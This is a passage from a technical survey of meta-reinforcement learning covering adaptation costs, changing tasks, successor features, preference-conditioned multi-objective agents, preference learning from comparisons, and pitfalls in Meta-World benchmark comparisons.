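| RL², slot machines | Up to 250 million steps | 10 to 500 pulls |
| RL², mazes | Up to 250 million steps | Two episodes of up to 250 steps |
| RL², random problems with ten states | Up to 2.5 billion steps | 100 to 1,000 steps |
| Vintix II | 710 million recorded steps | At most about 4,000 steps at a time |
| SPARC | 9 to 12 million updates | The last 50 steps |

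Meta-training is not always worth the computation. On the ten-state problems, RL² earned a reward of 156 over ten episodes, against 150 for the best hand-designed algorithm. Over 100 episodes it earned 1,914, against 1,974 for the best hand-designed algorithm. The hand-designed algorithms needed no meta-training, although the researchers gave some of them the true distribution of tasks. Meta-training makes more sense for problems such as mazes seen from the inside, where no comparable hand-designed method exists.

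The step count for Vintix II also leaves out some of the training required. Its training data required a capable expert for each of the 209 tasks, and those experts had to be trained first. Training the network then took eight high-end processors.

Some of the cost also moves to the moment of use, because the agent has to process its history before it acts. Suppose a trial has 25 episodes of 500 steps. A transformer that attends to every earlier step makes about 78 million look-backs over the trial. METTA makes about 150,000 look-backs to its summaries, plus one memory update per step. Najar and colleagues measured the time per action in milliseconds:

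| Steps in context | TrMRL | ECET, with 25 episodes of this length | METTA's memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| 500 | 9.2 | 105.4 | 2.2 |

For short histories, TrMRL is faster. For long ones, ECET is too slow for a robot that acts ten times a second, which has only 100 milliseconds for each action. METTA also took far fewer GPU-hours to train on ML10 than the transformer agents, and about as many as the older methods. These measurements all come from one type of GPU, an RTX 3090 Ti.

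The largest limitation is that a frozen network can use only the learning procedure that meta-training gave it. When Duan and colleagues let their maze agent continue for five episodes instead of the two it had trained for, its paths averaged 39 steps in the second episode and 44 in the fifth. An agent that adapts by gradient steps might improve further.

Tasks outside the training distribution are harder still. Zintgraf and colleagues warn that on such tasks VariBAD's belief would be wrong, and its policy would not have learned how to act on a belief unlike those in its training. The agent might then need more training, which the method was meant to avoid. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several ways of inferring the task from recorded data, and all of them had difficulty with entirely new Meta-World environments.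 More varied training environments improved the results, but they also increase the computation needed for meta-training.

### When the task changes midway

Most of these agents train on trials in which the task never changes, so they learn to treat all their experience as evidence about one task. This assumption hurts their performance when the task changes partway through, such as when a road freezes during a journey.

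Suppose the truck in the earlier example taps its brakes ten times on a dry road without slipping, and then the road freezes. An agent that believes the road can't change needs 11 slips before it considers ice more likely than not, while an agent that allows a 1% chance of ice forming between one tap and the next needs only two.

PEARL and Vintix II would handle such changes especially poorly because their designers deliberately removed information about order. PEARL multiplies the evidence from all steps together, so their order doesn't affect the result, and Vintix II trains on shuffled steps. This is sensible when the task is fixed, but neither design gives recent evidence more weight. If PEARL's context holds 100 steps from the old task and 10 equally informative steps from the new one, its estimate will move only about a tenth of the way to the new task. Vintix II drops its oldest steps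 only when its context is full.

SPARC forgets quickly because it reads only the last 50 steps. A short window limits the damage from outdated evidence, but it also discards anything the agent learned earlier, such as the location of a goal that it found two episodes ago. Run and Ding point out that age alone is a poor guide, because old experience becomes useful again if an earlier task returns. They propose judging each item in the context by how much it improves the agent's decisions now. For an item c, its value is

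ν(c) = E[ Q(s, a | C) − Q(s, a | C without c) ]

where Q is the expected return when the agent acts on the context given. A negative value means that the agent would do better without the item. This definition is hard to apply during use because the agent doesn't know these expected returns, but researchers can estimate them in a simulator by removing items and comparing the results.

Run and Ding argue that the usual tests cannot reveal this weakness. In a test on held-out tasks, the agent starts with an empty memory, so it never has to discard anything, and an average return can hide a long failure after a change. They recommend changing the task partway through and measuring how long the agent takes to recover. They add that an agent may fail such a test because it trained only on tasks in which old evidence never became wrong, rather than because its network is too small.

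METTA has not yet been tested on changing tasks, which Najar and colleagues leave to future work. If designers know when a change happens, as with a rise in fuel prices, they can avoid the problem by clearing the memory.

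## When only the preferences change

When fuel becomes more expensive, the roads and the truck stay the same and only the preference vector, w, changes. This is the easiest kind of change to handle, because everything the agent has learned about how the truck moves is still correct. The designers can also give the agent the new preferences directly, whereas the agents in the last section had to infer their task from experience.

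The agent still needs a way to turn new preferences into new behaviour. It can store a separate expected return for each objective, take the preferences as an input, or fine-tune from a meta-learned starting point.

### Storing a return for each objective

Suppose the objectives are speed and economy, and in some state one action leads to returns of (10, 0) and another to (6, 5). If only speed counts, w = (1, 0), the totals are 10 and 6, and the agent should take the first action. If both count equally, w = (½, ½), the totals are 5 and 5.5, and the second action is better. An agent that stored the pairs can switch without new training. An agent that stored only the totals 10 and 6 can't, because those numbers contain no information about economy.

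Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, call such a list the *successor features* of an action. They assume that the reward at each step is a weighted sum, r = φ · w, where φ is a list of features of that step. The features can simply be the separate rewards for each objective. It follows that

Q_π(s, a) = ψ_π(s, a) · w, with ψ_π(s, a) = E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …]

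Here φ₀, φ₁ and so on are the features of successive steps when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows policy π. The list ψ satisfies a Bellman equation with the features in place of the reward, so the agent can learn ψ with ordinary value-learning algorithms.

For the truck that drove past stops A, B and C, the old policy of always driving forward had a discounted arrival reward of 0.81 at A and a discounted number of moves of 2.71 (1 + 0.9 + 0.81). When each move starts to cost 0.6, the policy's value at A becomes 0.81 − 0.6 × 2.71 = −0.82. An agent that bootstraps a single number needs three rounds of updates to reach this value, while an agent with successor features needs one multiplication. The same calculation gives −0.73 for waiting one step and then driving, which is higher, so the agent waits.

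An agent that isn't told the new preferences can estimate them by using ordinary regression to fit w to the rewards it receives. With three objectives and no noise, three sufficiently different steps are enough. Designers can also let the agent choose the features, as Barreto and colleagues did in some of their tests. A follow-up paper, *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018), replaced the features with the rewards of other tasks.

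### Combining several stored policies

The value of −0.73 for waiting is too low, since a truck that keeps waiting gets a total reward of 0. The error arises because ψ is computed for one particular later policy, here the old habit of driving forward. The truck still chose correctly, but the same error can lead an agent to choose wrongly.

Suppose the returns (10, 0) and (6, 5) both assume that the agent will later follow a policy trained for speed alone. If the agent has also stored a policy trained to balance speed and economy, it can look up each action's returns under either policy. The table gives these returns, with the total for w = (½, ½) after each pair.

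| Policy followed afterwards | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for speed | (10, 0), total 5 | (6, 5), total 5.5 |
| Trained for balance | (7, 6), total 6.5 | (4, 5), total 4.5 |

With only the speed policy in store, the agent would take the second action. With both, it takes the first. Barreto and colleagues call this *generalised policy improvement*. In every state, the agent picks the action with the highest value under any stored policy:

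π(s) = argmax_a max_i ψ_i(s, a) · w

If the stored values are exact, the combined policy is provably at least as good as the best stored policy under the new preferences. If the values are wrong by up to ε, it may fall short of that policy by up to 2ε/(1 − γ). The combined policy can also beat every stored one, because the agent chooses again in each state and can follow different policies in different parts of a task.

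A second theorem limits how far the agent can fall short of the best possible policy. With exact values, the shortfall is at most

(2 / (1 − γ)) · φ_max · min_j ‖w − w_j‖

where φ_max is the largest possible length of the feature list and the last factor is the distance to the nearest preference vector that the agent has already solved. This guarantee is often weak. Suppose that γ is 0.9, φ_max is 1, and the haulage firm moves from the weights (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) to (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). The distance is 0.28, so the agent could lose up to 5.7, but under the new weights no policy can earn more than 6. A firm that wanted a useful guarantee would have to store policies for many closely spaced preferences.

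The method did much better in practice than this bound suggests. Barreto and colleagues tested it in a simulated space of four rooms with three classes of object, whose rewards changed every 20,000 steps. Across 250 such changes, the agent's average return was more than double that of an earlier method for reusing policies, which had roughly double the return of plain Q-learning. The agent trained throughout and stored a new set of successor features at each change.

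They also trained a simulated two-joint arm to reach 4 of 12 targets. While it practised reaching one target, it improved on all the others, including the 8 it never trained on. However, the designers had built the possible goals into the agent's features in advance, because the features were the distances to all 12 targets.

### One policy that takes the preferences as an input

A library of policies takes up memory, and the agent has to evaluate all of them before each action. The alternative is a single network that receives w along with the state. During training, designers usually draw a new w at random for each episode and use it to combine the separate rewards. Afterwards, a user can change w without retraining, even during an episode. *PCHC* (2026) uses such a policy for a humanoid robot, with one value network for the task and another for each competing objective. Li (2024), in *Multi-expert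 Preference Alignment in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a warehouse robot whose priorities depend on the date or the part of the building.

Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developed an early network of this kind for preferences that change over time. It learned about each preference vector separately, even though experience under one is often useful for another. Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, addressed this with *envelope Q-learning*. Their network estimates a list of returns, Q(s, a, w), with one entry per objective. Its training target is

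y = r_vec + γ Q(s′, a*, w*)

where a* and w* are the action and the preference vector that maximise w · Q(s′, a′, w′) over all a′ and w′. The agent still scores the outcomes with the w it was given, but it may use an outcome that it discovered while practising for a different w′.

Suppose the agent is practising for w = (½, ½), and its estimate for the next state under this preference is (10, 0), which is worth 5. While practising for w′ = (0.4, 0.6), it found a way to earn (6, 5). An update that considers only the current preference would use (10, 0) and might take a long time to rediscover (6, 5). The envelope update uses (6, 5) immediately, because it is worth 5.5 under w.

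Yang and colleagues proved that repeated updates of this kind converge to values that are optimal for every w, if the agent can apply them exactly. In practice they had to approximate the maximum, because there are infinitely many preferences. They also trained the network in two overlapping phases, first mainly to predict each objective's return and then mainly to get the weighted total right. In Super Mario Bros., with random preferences, their agent scored about twice as much on average as the method that treats preferences separately.

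The trained agent can also infer a hidden preference from total rewards alone. It keeps its network fixed and searches for the preference vector w that earns the highest total reward. This takes only a few episodes because w has far fewer parameters than the network.

### What a preference input cannot do

Training for every preference requires more data at the start than training for one. Agents can avoid collecting some of this data by reusing each recorded step under other preferences. *Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most algorithms that store old experience don't reuse it this way, and adds this reuse to one that lacks it.

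The choice of replacement preferences matters, though. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a one-legged robot that falls over within a few dozen steps, whatever preference its user requested. If the algorithm replaces each requested preference with the trade-off the robot achieved, the network trains on a narrow cluster of preferences instead of the full range. Yang and colleagues drew their replacements at random, which keeps the range wide.

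A weighted sum also can't reach every compromise on the Pareto front. Suppose three policies earn (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). None is better than another on both objectives, so all three are on the front. But for any weights that add up to 1, one of the extreme policies has a weighted sum of at least 5, while the balanced policy has only 4. A user who asks for equal weights will therefore get one of the extreme policies. An agent could toss a coin before each trip to choose between them and average (5, 5), but each trip would still earn nothing on one objective.

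The *Tchebycheff* method solves this by combining the objectives differently. It measures how far each objective falls short of its best possible value, multiplies each shortfall by its weight, and chooses the policy whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With equal weights and a best value of 10 for each objective, the largest weighted shortfall is 5 for the extreme policies and 3 for the balanced one, so the method chooses the balanced one.

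A preference input also doesn't help when the firm adds an objective, such as noise at night, because the network has no input for it and has never learned to predict it. An agent with successor features can partly adapt by learning one more entry of ψ for each stored policy. But if none of those policies drives quietly, the combined policy probably won't either.

The network may also learn to ignore the preferences, and de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* that the usual scores can miss this. One common score, *expected utility*, is computed by drawing many preference vectors and crediting the agent, for each one, with the best outcome it produced under any preference. Suppose an agent scores 0 on speed and 10 on economy when a user asks for speed, and the reverse when the user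 asks for economy. It always does the opposite of what the user wants, but its expected utility is as high as that of an agent that follows the preferences.

They propose measuring *controllability* instead, using the rank correlation between an objective's weight and its return. A correlation of 1 means that the return always rises with the weight, and −1 means that it always falls. An agent that ignored the weights would score around 0.

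*TORA* (2026) avoids training on preferences altogether. It learns from recorded data and brings in the preferences only when the agent is in use.

### Meta-learning over preference vectors

MAML can treat each preference vector w as a task. Chen, Ghadirzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-Learning for Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, use its first-order version to train a *meta-policy* on randomly drawn preference vectors, alternating between adaptation and meta-training. They then briefly fine-tune a copy of the meta-policy for each preference vector of interest, which gives a separate policy for each one.

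Chen and colleagues tested this on five simulated tasks and compared it with training a separate policy from scratch for each of 30 preference vectors. In the hardest task, a humanoid had to move forward while the rewards weighed its speed against energy use, collisions and strain on its joints. Fine-tuning took 70 iterations per preference, compared with 4,000 from scratch. But meta-training had already used 690 updates, each covering 30 preference vectors at the equivalent of five ordinary iterations per vector, or 103,500 iterations in total. All 30 policies therefore took about 105,600 iterations with meta-learning, 12% fewer than the 120,000 without it.

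Counting fine-tuning as well, the humanoid's meta-training pays for itself from the 27th preference onwards. The same arithmetic is less favourable for most of the other tasks:

| Task | Meta-training, iterations | One policy from scratch, iterations | Policies from scratch for the cost of meta-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching with an arm | 60,000 | 1,000 | 60 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 60,000 | 1,000 | 60 |
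| Running, half-cheetah | 30,000 | 2,000 | 15 |
| Running, ant | 75,000 | 2,000 | 38 |
| Running, humanoid | 103,500 | 4,000 | 26 |

On three of the five tasks, meta-training alone cost more than training all 30 policies from scratch.

Meta-learning often produced better policies, however. Chen and colleagues compared the sets of policies by hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible outcomes a set covers. Meta-learning was ahead by 7% on the lander, 8% on the half-cheetah and 21% on the ant, but 28% behind on the arm. The published humanoid figures differ by a factor of about 100, almost certainly because of a misprinted exponent. Chen and colleagues write elsewhere that the humanoid advantage was almost 10% and took 30,000 more iterations to reach, which would bring the total above what training from scratch required.

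The meta-policy plausibly does better on hard tasks because it starts with useful skills. When saving energy matters most, a humanoid trained from random weights soon learns to fall over and lie still. The meta-policy can already walk, so fine-tuning can teach it to walk using less energy. But it still needs some practice in the environment for each new preference, while a policy that takes the preference as an input needs none.

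### Training related objectives together

One network may not serve many objectives well, because an update that helps with one can harm another. *Scalable Multi-Objective and Meta Reinforcement Learning via Gradient Estimation* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025; presented at AAAI 2026) divides the objectives into groups and trains one policy per group. The difficulty is finding good groups without training a policy on every possible combination, since ten objectives have 1,023 non-empty subsets.

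PolicyGradEx trains one policy on all the objectives, records its gradients, and uses them to estimate how well the policy would do after fine-tuning on random subsets of the objectives. It groups together objectives that do well in the same subsets. The estimate treats the network as approximately linear. Its error was around 2% or less when fine-tuning moved the weights by up to 1%, but reached as much as 10% when they moved by 5%.

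The table gives the average success on ten robot-arm tasks from Meta-World.

| Training method | Success |
|---|---|
| One policy for all ten tasks | 71.3% |
| CARE, the best earlier method | 84.0% |
| Three random groups | 58.2% |
| Three groups by similarity of gradients | 69.6% |
| Three groups from PolicyGradEx | 94.0% |

The poor result for random groups means the choice of groups matters more than the number of policies. PolicyGradEx found its groups with up to 26 times less computation than full training on the subsets would have taken, but this saving doesn't apply to training the final policies. The policies were tested on the same ten tasks they were trained on, so the 94% is not comparable with the scores on held-out Meta-World tasks in earlier sections.

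Zhang and colleagues also used the groups to choose training tasks for MAML, then tested it on 50 unseen tasks in each of three environments. MAML trained this way clearly beat the best alternative at balancing a pole and at driving, but by only 82.8 to 80.8 at landing a spacecraft, with an uncertainty of 6.9 on each figure. These tasks differed in features such as gravity and pole length, and the Meta-World tasks also differ in their dynamics, so the results are only indirect evidence about changes of preference.

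### Language models with changing preferences

Developers of language models face the same problem when users disagree about how cautious, brief or thorough an answer should be. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually combines these qualities into one fixed score. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reviews methods that keep them separate. One of them, MODPO, can reuse its reward models for any preference vector but must still train a separate language model for each. Another, CLP, trains one model that combines several sets of weights according to the user's preferences. CLP's developers found that models given the preference in the prompt followed it more reliably when trained on a narrower range of preferences.

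*One Model, Many Goals* (ICLR 2026) studies language-model agents whose users change their minds after release, when the weights are fixed. It attributes the agents' weak response to preferences partly to the usual training procedure, which samples one preference per update. Updates for conflicting preferences interfere, and the model becomes less sensitive to its input.

The proposed method, MERIDIAN, trains on each preference separately for a while and then combines the model weights with a Reptile-style update. It also replaces the weighted sum with a smoothed version of the Tchebycheff method, so it can reach compromises like (4, 4). Compared with earlier methods, MERIDIAN covered the possible trade-offs more densely, matched extreme requests more closely and did better on preferences that it had not trained on. Those preferences were new weightings of familiar objectives, so the model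 would still need further training for an entirely new goal.

*LifeAlign* (2025) addresses that harder case, in which new goals arrive one after another. It trains the model on each goal in turn and consolidates what the model has learned, to keep it from forgetting earlier goals. Each new goal therefore requires another round of training.

### Goals that people express through comparisons

All these methods need someone to state the preferences as numbers. Many people can't do this, but they can watch two short clips of behaviour and pick the better one. A *reward model* can learn from such choices. If it assigns the clips total rewards of R₁ and R₂, the usual assumption is that a person prefers the first with probability

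P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

Training adjusts the model until these probabilities fit the person's answers. The person's time is now the scarce resource. PEBBLE, an earlier method, needed 25,000 comparisons to teach a simulated arm to open a drawer.

In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) used MAML to pretrain the reward model on ten Meta-World tasks, so that it could adapt to a new task after a few comparisons. They tested it on six other tasks with a simulated judge, and it generally matched PEBBLE with a twentieth of the comparisons. For the drawer task, a twentieth of the 25,000 comparisons is still 1,250.

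Simpler tasks needed few enough answers for real people to provide them. Four users each gave 48 answers to teach a simulated arm to reach a hidden target, and the new method beat PEBBLE for all four. In a separate test, one expert user spent between 22 minutes and an hour per task, including the time the agent spent training between questions. The method tolerated mistakes as long as at least about 75% of a user's answers agreed with the true goal.

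On a physical arm, the method came closer to the target than PEBBLE in all four tests, but its average distance from the target was between 5.6 and 18.8 cm. Hejna and Sadigh counted a reach as successful within 2.5 cm and a push within 5 cm, so the average was outside the success threshold in every test.

This approach reduces the number of human answers needed but saves little else. Pretraining for Meta-World used 6,000 comparisons for each of 250 task variations, or 1.5 million in total, although a program could generate them from known rewards. The agent still has to train its policy on each new task, because only the reward model carries over.

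Ren, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation*, remove the policy training as well. Their agent, ANOLE, builds on PEARL, so its policy takes as input a short list of numbers, z, that describes the task. The agent needs no new experience in the environment to adapt to a new goal. It draws many candidates for z and asks a person to compare pairs of recorded episodes, choosing pairs on which the candidates disagree. After ten answers, it keeps the candidate that contradicts the fewest of them.

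The procedure resembles a game of twenty questions with a player who sometimes lies. If every answer is right, each can eliminate half the candidates, so ten answers can identify one candidate out of 1,024. If up to two answers may be wrong, each candidate has 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 possible patterns of error, so ten answers can guarantee the right choice among at most 1,024 / 56, or about 18, candidates. ANOLE uses this kind of count to choose its questions, so that a wrong answer doesn't eliminate the right candidate. When 20% of the answers were wrong, it lost much less performance than a version that discarded every candidate an answer contradicted. The two did equally well when all the answers were right.

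When people gave the answers, 6.2% were wrong, and ANOLE did better than with the simulated judge. But the goals were only directions for a simulated robot to run in. In two of the three tests the robot could be asked to run only forwards or backwards, so a single correct answer could settle the goal. ANOLE also assumes that the dynamics stay the same.

Recent research applies the idea to language models. A general reward model learns from huge numbers of comparisons, but no single user will provide that many, and other users' answers may conflict with theirs. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) therefore meta-learns a starting point from which the reward model can adapt to each user with a few examples. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) does something similar for languages with little human preference data.

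## How adaptation in a few steps is measured

The methods described so far all aim to adapt quickly, but researchers measure adaptation speed in several ways, which can rank the same agents differently. Even studies that use the same named test may differ in what the agent could see, how long it practised and how the researchers averaged the results.

### The adaptation curve

An *adaptation curve* plots an agent's performance on a new task against how much it has practiced that task. The invented figures below are success rates for an agent with a memory, one that fine-tunes a pretrained network, and one that starts from random weights.

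| Environment steps on the new task | Memory | Fine-tuning | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 35% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| 100,000 | 62% | 75% | 15% |
| 5 million | 62% | 85% | 90% |

Papers usually take one or more of four numbers from such a curve, and each of the three agents wins on at least one of them:

- **Score before adaptation.** Fine-tuning leads with 35%.
- **Score after K steps.** If K is 5,000, the agent with a memory leads with 60%.
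- **Steps to reach a threshold.** The agent with a memory reaches 60% first, but it never reaches 70%.
- **Final score.** The agent trained from scratch leads with 90%.

Many papers show how fast an agent adapts only in a graph, so Hoppmann and Scholz propose explicit definitions. *Adaptation speed* is the slope of the performance curve plotted against training iterations, such as gradient updates. If J(k) is the score after k updates, the speed at that point is roughly J(k + 1) − J(k). For the cheetah that Finn and colleagues trained with MAML to run forwards or backwards, the speed was 344 points for the first update, 20 for the second and 3 for the third. *Sample efficiency* is performance as a function of the amount of data, usually measured in environment steps in reinforcement learning.

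Counting updates and counting environment steps can rank agents differently. Suppose one agent makes a single update from 5,000 steps, another makes 500 updates from 500 steps, and both end with the same score. The first needs far fewer updates, but the second needs a tenth of the data, which matters more on a physical robot.

A flat curve is hard to interpret. When Najar and colleagues tested METTA on a cheetah that had to work out its target speed, its return was high in the first episode and stayed high. The agent probably adapted within that episode, which a curve with one point per episode can't show. But the curve would also be flat if the agent didn't need to adapt or couldn't.

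Researchers also have to decide whether to count an agent's score while it practises. Suppose one agent scores 0 while it explores and 10 in its second episode, and another scores 6 in both. The first agent wins if only the last episode counts, but the second has the higher average. A company can ignore the exploratory episode if its agent practises in a simulator, but not if it practises with real trucks.

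### How much practice a few steps involve

"A few steps" can mean a few gradient updates, a few episodes or a few environment steps. A "shot" is one labelled example in image recognition but, as Hoppmann and Scholz explain, one whole episode in meta-reinforcement learning. The table converts several published tests into environment steps.

| Test | Practice as described | Environment steps |
|---|---|---|
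| MAML on Meta-World's ML10 | One gradient update | 5,000 |
| MAML on Meta-World's ML45 | One gradient update | 10,000 |
| METTA on Meta-World | 25 episodes | 12,500 |
| METTA on the cheetah | 25 episodes | 2,500 |

A robot that takes ten actions a second would need about 17 minutes of continuous movement for the single update on ML45, plus the time to put the objects back after each episode. An agent with a memory makes no gradient updates on a new task, so counting updates would leave out its practice. Environment steps are the fairest common unit when data are hard to collect, and papers that report updates should also give the number and length of the episodes behind each one.

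### New variations and new kinds of task

Tests of adaptation also differ in how new their tasks are to the agent. Most early studies of meta-reinforcement learning varied one or two numbers, such as the direction in which a simulated robot had to run. Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019) argued in *Meta-World* that an agent trained this way can't be expected to learn an entirely different skill quickly. For example, an agent that has never encountered a door has little chance of opening one after a few attempts.

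They therefore built 50 kinds of task for one simulated robot arm, such as opening a window, hammering and placing an object on a shelf. Strictly speaking, every new goal position is a new task, because it changes the reward. Here, a *task family* means a kind of task, such as opening windows, and a *variation* means a particular arrangement of objects and goals. A few numbers can describe how two variations differ, but not how pushing a puck differs from opening a window.

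Positions vary within every family. If they were fixed, the network could tell a door from a drawer by memorising their positions. Varied positions also make the families overlap, since pushing a block and closing a drawer can look almost the same from some starting positions.

Meta-World has three main tests for meta-learning:

| Test | Training | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| ML1 | One family, 50 variations | The same family, 50 new variations |
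| ML10 | 10 families | 5 other families |
| ML45 | 45 families | 5 other families |

ML1 measures adaptation to a new variation of a familiar task, while ML10 and ML45 measure adaptation to an unfamiliar kind of task. Yu and colleagues deliberately chose training task families that resemble the test families, so even ML45 does not test whether an agent can learn something unrelated to its training. MT10 and MT50 test multi-task learning. They use the same families for training and testing, and the agent receives the task's identity as an input, so a high score on them is not evidence of adaptation.

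Rewards are a poor basis for comparing task families, so Meta-World counts successes. An attempt usually counts as a success if the object ends up close enough to its target. The limit is 5 cm for pushing a puck, 2 cm for pressing a handle and 12 cm for pushing an object with a stick.

Yu and colleagues tested three algorithms, with ten training runs each:

| Algorithm | ML10, training families | ML10, held-out families | ML45, training families | ML45, held-out families |
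|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 44.4% | 31.6% | 40.7% | 39.9% |
| RL² | 86.9% | 35.8% | 70.0% | 33.3% |
| PEARL | 23.2% | 13.0% | 14.5% | 22.0% |

Hoppmann and Scholz recommend looking at the gap between an agent's performance on training tasks and on test tasks, and call a large gap *meta-overfitting*. On ML10 the gap was 51 percentage points for RL² and 13 for MAML, but RL² did slightly better than MAML on the held-out families. PEARL had a small gap because it failed at most of the training tasks too. The gap helps locate an agent's weakness, but how useful the agent would be has to be judged from its held-out score.

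The scores in the table are averages of *maximum* success rates, apparently the highest each run reached during training. The maximum of several noisy measurements tends to be higher than the true value. If an agent's true success rate stayed at 30% and each measurement had a typical error of 5 points, the best of ten measurements would average nearly 38%.

### Two versions of the rewards

Meta-World's reward functions changed after its release, and many researchers unknowingly compared results from two incompatible versions (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025, *Meta-World+*). The original rewards, V1, were adapted from a single reward function for picking up and placing an object. On that task, they range from slightly below zero to about 1,200 per step. The later rewards, V2, range from 0 to 10 on every task. The conference version of Yu and colleagues' paper used V1, and the updated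 version, which contains the scores above, used V2.

Mixing V1 and V2 results produced false rankings in multi-task learning. One published comparison on MT10 gave 71.8% for Soft Modularization, 85.4% for PaCo and 88.7% for MOORE, but the first figure came from V1 and the other two from V2. When McLean and colleagues ran all three on V2, Soft Modularization scored 84.9%, PaCo 73.6% and MOORE 83.2%, so the method that had ranked last came out slightly ahead.

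For meta-learning, they ran MAML and RL² on ML10 and ML45 with both versions. Their protocol has four parts:

1. The agent practises for 10 episodes on a held-out task.
2. It then plays 3 test episodes for each goal position.
3. The researchers repeat the whole experiment, including training, with ten random seeds.
4. They report the interquartile mean with a 95% confidence interval.

The *interquartile mean* leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. If eight runs score 28, 30, 31, 32, 33, 34, 36 and 96, the ordinary mean is 40, which is higher than seven of the eight. The interquartile mean is 32.5. Leaving out the extremes keeps a single lucky run from distorting the result, but it can also hide a method's occasional complete failures.

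McLean and colleagues found no statistical difference between MAML on V1, MAML on V2 and RL² on V2. RL² did much worse on V1, probably because its network, unlike MAML's, receives the raw reward as an input, and inputs as large as 1,200 are hard to learn from. A researcher who tested both algorithms only on V1 would conclude that MAML was the better method, although the difference probably came from the scale of the rewards.

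Ten runs may be too few to detect a modest difference, so the lack of a statistical difference does not prove that the methods are equally good. It does mean that a lead of a few points, like that of RL² over MAML on ML10 in Yu and colleagues' table, is weak evidence that one method is better. McLean and colleagues advise researchers to state which software version they used and to run rival methods themselves instead of copying published scores.

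### What the agent is allowed to see

Using the same reward version is not enough to make scores comparable, because papers also differ in whether they show the agent the goal. METTA could see the goal on ML10. Najar and colleagues also show it on ML45 and hide it only in ML1. McLean and colleagues state the opposite rule for meta-learning in general, that the software fills the goal's place in the observation with zeros. Both papers state their choice explicitly and present it as the normal one.

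The original paper may have allowed the disagreement. Yu and colleagues specify that the agent doesn't see the goal in ML1, but for ML10 and ML45 they specify only that it isn't told which task it is doing.

Whether the agent sees the goal changes what it has to learn. Suppose that a goal can lie anywhere in a 30 cm square and an attempt succeeds within 5 cm of it. An arm that can push perfectly but doesn't know the goal would succeed about 9% of the time by pushing the object to a random spot. It can do better by trying several spots and comparing the rewards, but that takes practice. An arm that sees the goal can succeed on the first attempt. Najar and colleagues also let the positions of objects and goals change between episodes of the same trial, so remembering those positions would not help.

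| | Yu and colleagues | McLean and colleagues | Najar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal visible in ML10 | Not specified | No | Yes |
| Practice episodes | 10 for MAML | 10 | Up to 25 |
| Training runs | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Reported score | Average of maximum success | Interquartile mean | Mean |
| Uncertainty | Not given with the scores | 95% interval | One standard error |

METTA also reports error bars of one standard error on either side of the mean, whereas McLean and colleagues report 95% intervals. With five runs, a 95% interval is nearly three times as wide, so METTA's results look more precise than they would if it used 95% intervals.

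METTA's success rate of over 50% on held-out families therefore can't be compared with the 31.6% that Yu and colleagues report for MAML. The fair comparison is with the other agents in Najar and colleagues' experiment, which had the same goals and the same practice. METTA's large lead over them is good evidence that it recognises unfamiliar task families better, but the experiment did not test whether it finds hidden goals better on ML10.

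Papers also describe the same test differently. Yu and colleagues treat the training and held-out families as draws from one task distribution, while Najar and colleagues call the held-out families *out-of-distribution*, meaning unlike anything in the training distribution. So a claim of out-of-distribution adaptation can refer to the same five tasks as a claim of ordinary generalisation.

### Whether the test requires adaptation at all

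Some tests hide a property of the environment, such as a wind or a robot's mass, and assume that the agent must identify it to do well. Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, show that this assumption can be wrong. They propose measuring the *predictive headroom*, which is how much better one could predict the next state if one knew the hidden property:

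headroom = E[ log P(s′ | s, a, hidden property) − log P(s′ | s, a) ]

The expectation is over the situations the agent visits. Suppose a hidden wind blows left or right with equal probability and always moves the agent one cell. An observer who doesn't know its direction gives each outcome a probability of ½, so the headroom is log 2, or 0.69. If the agent's position already shows the direction with 95% certainty, because the wind has been pushing it that way for some time, the headroom falls to 0.20, since an agent with no memory could predict nearly as well as one that had identified the wind.

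Smirnov and colleagues let an agent act at random for 5,000 episodes in each of three environments. They first calculated how much, on average, the hidden property affected the next state across a standard set of situations, and then how much headroom remained in the situations the agent visited.

| Hidden property | Effect over standard situations | Headroom in visited situations |
|---|---|---|
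| Wind on a grid | 0.871 | 0.077 |
| Chance that an action fails | 0.062 | 0.055 |
| Corner that attracts a moving point | 1.006 | 0.109 |

All three tests leave little for a memory to add, for different reasons. The chance of failure hardly changes the next state on average. The wind and the attracting corner have large effects, but their traces build up in the agent's position and speed. When the researchers moved the agent on the grid to a random cell every two steps, which erased those traces, the headroom rose to 0.723. Resetting the moving point's position alone raised its headroom only from 0.112 to 0.143, because its speed still revealed the corner. Resetting both raised it to 0.473.

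Randomising a simulator's physics, even over a wide range, therefore doesn't guarantee that a test requires the agent to identify its task. The results fit the racing experiment, where a policy without memory finished the Catalunya track with every unfamiliar car. But Smirnov and colleagues measured only one-step predictions under random actions, and trained no policies. A skilled agent would encounter different situations, and a small gain in prediction could still matter for control. Smirnov and colleagues also kept the rewards the same, so their measure can't detect a hidden goal.

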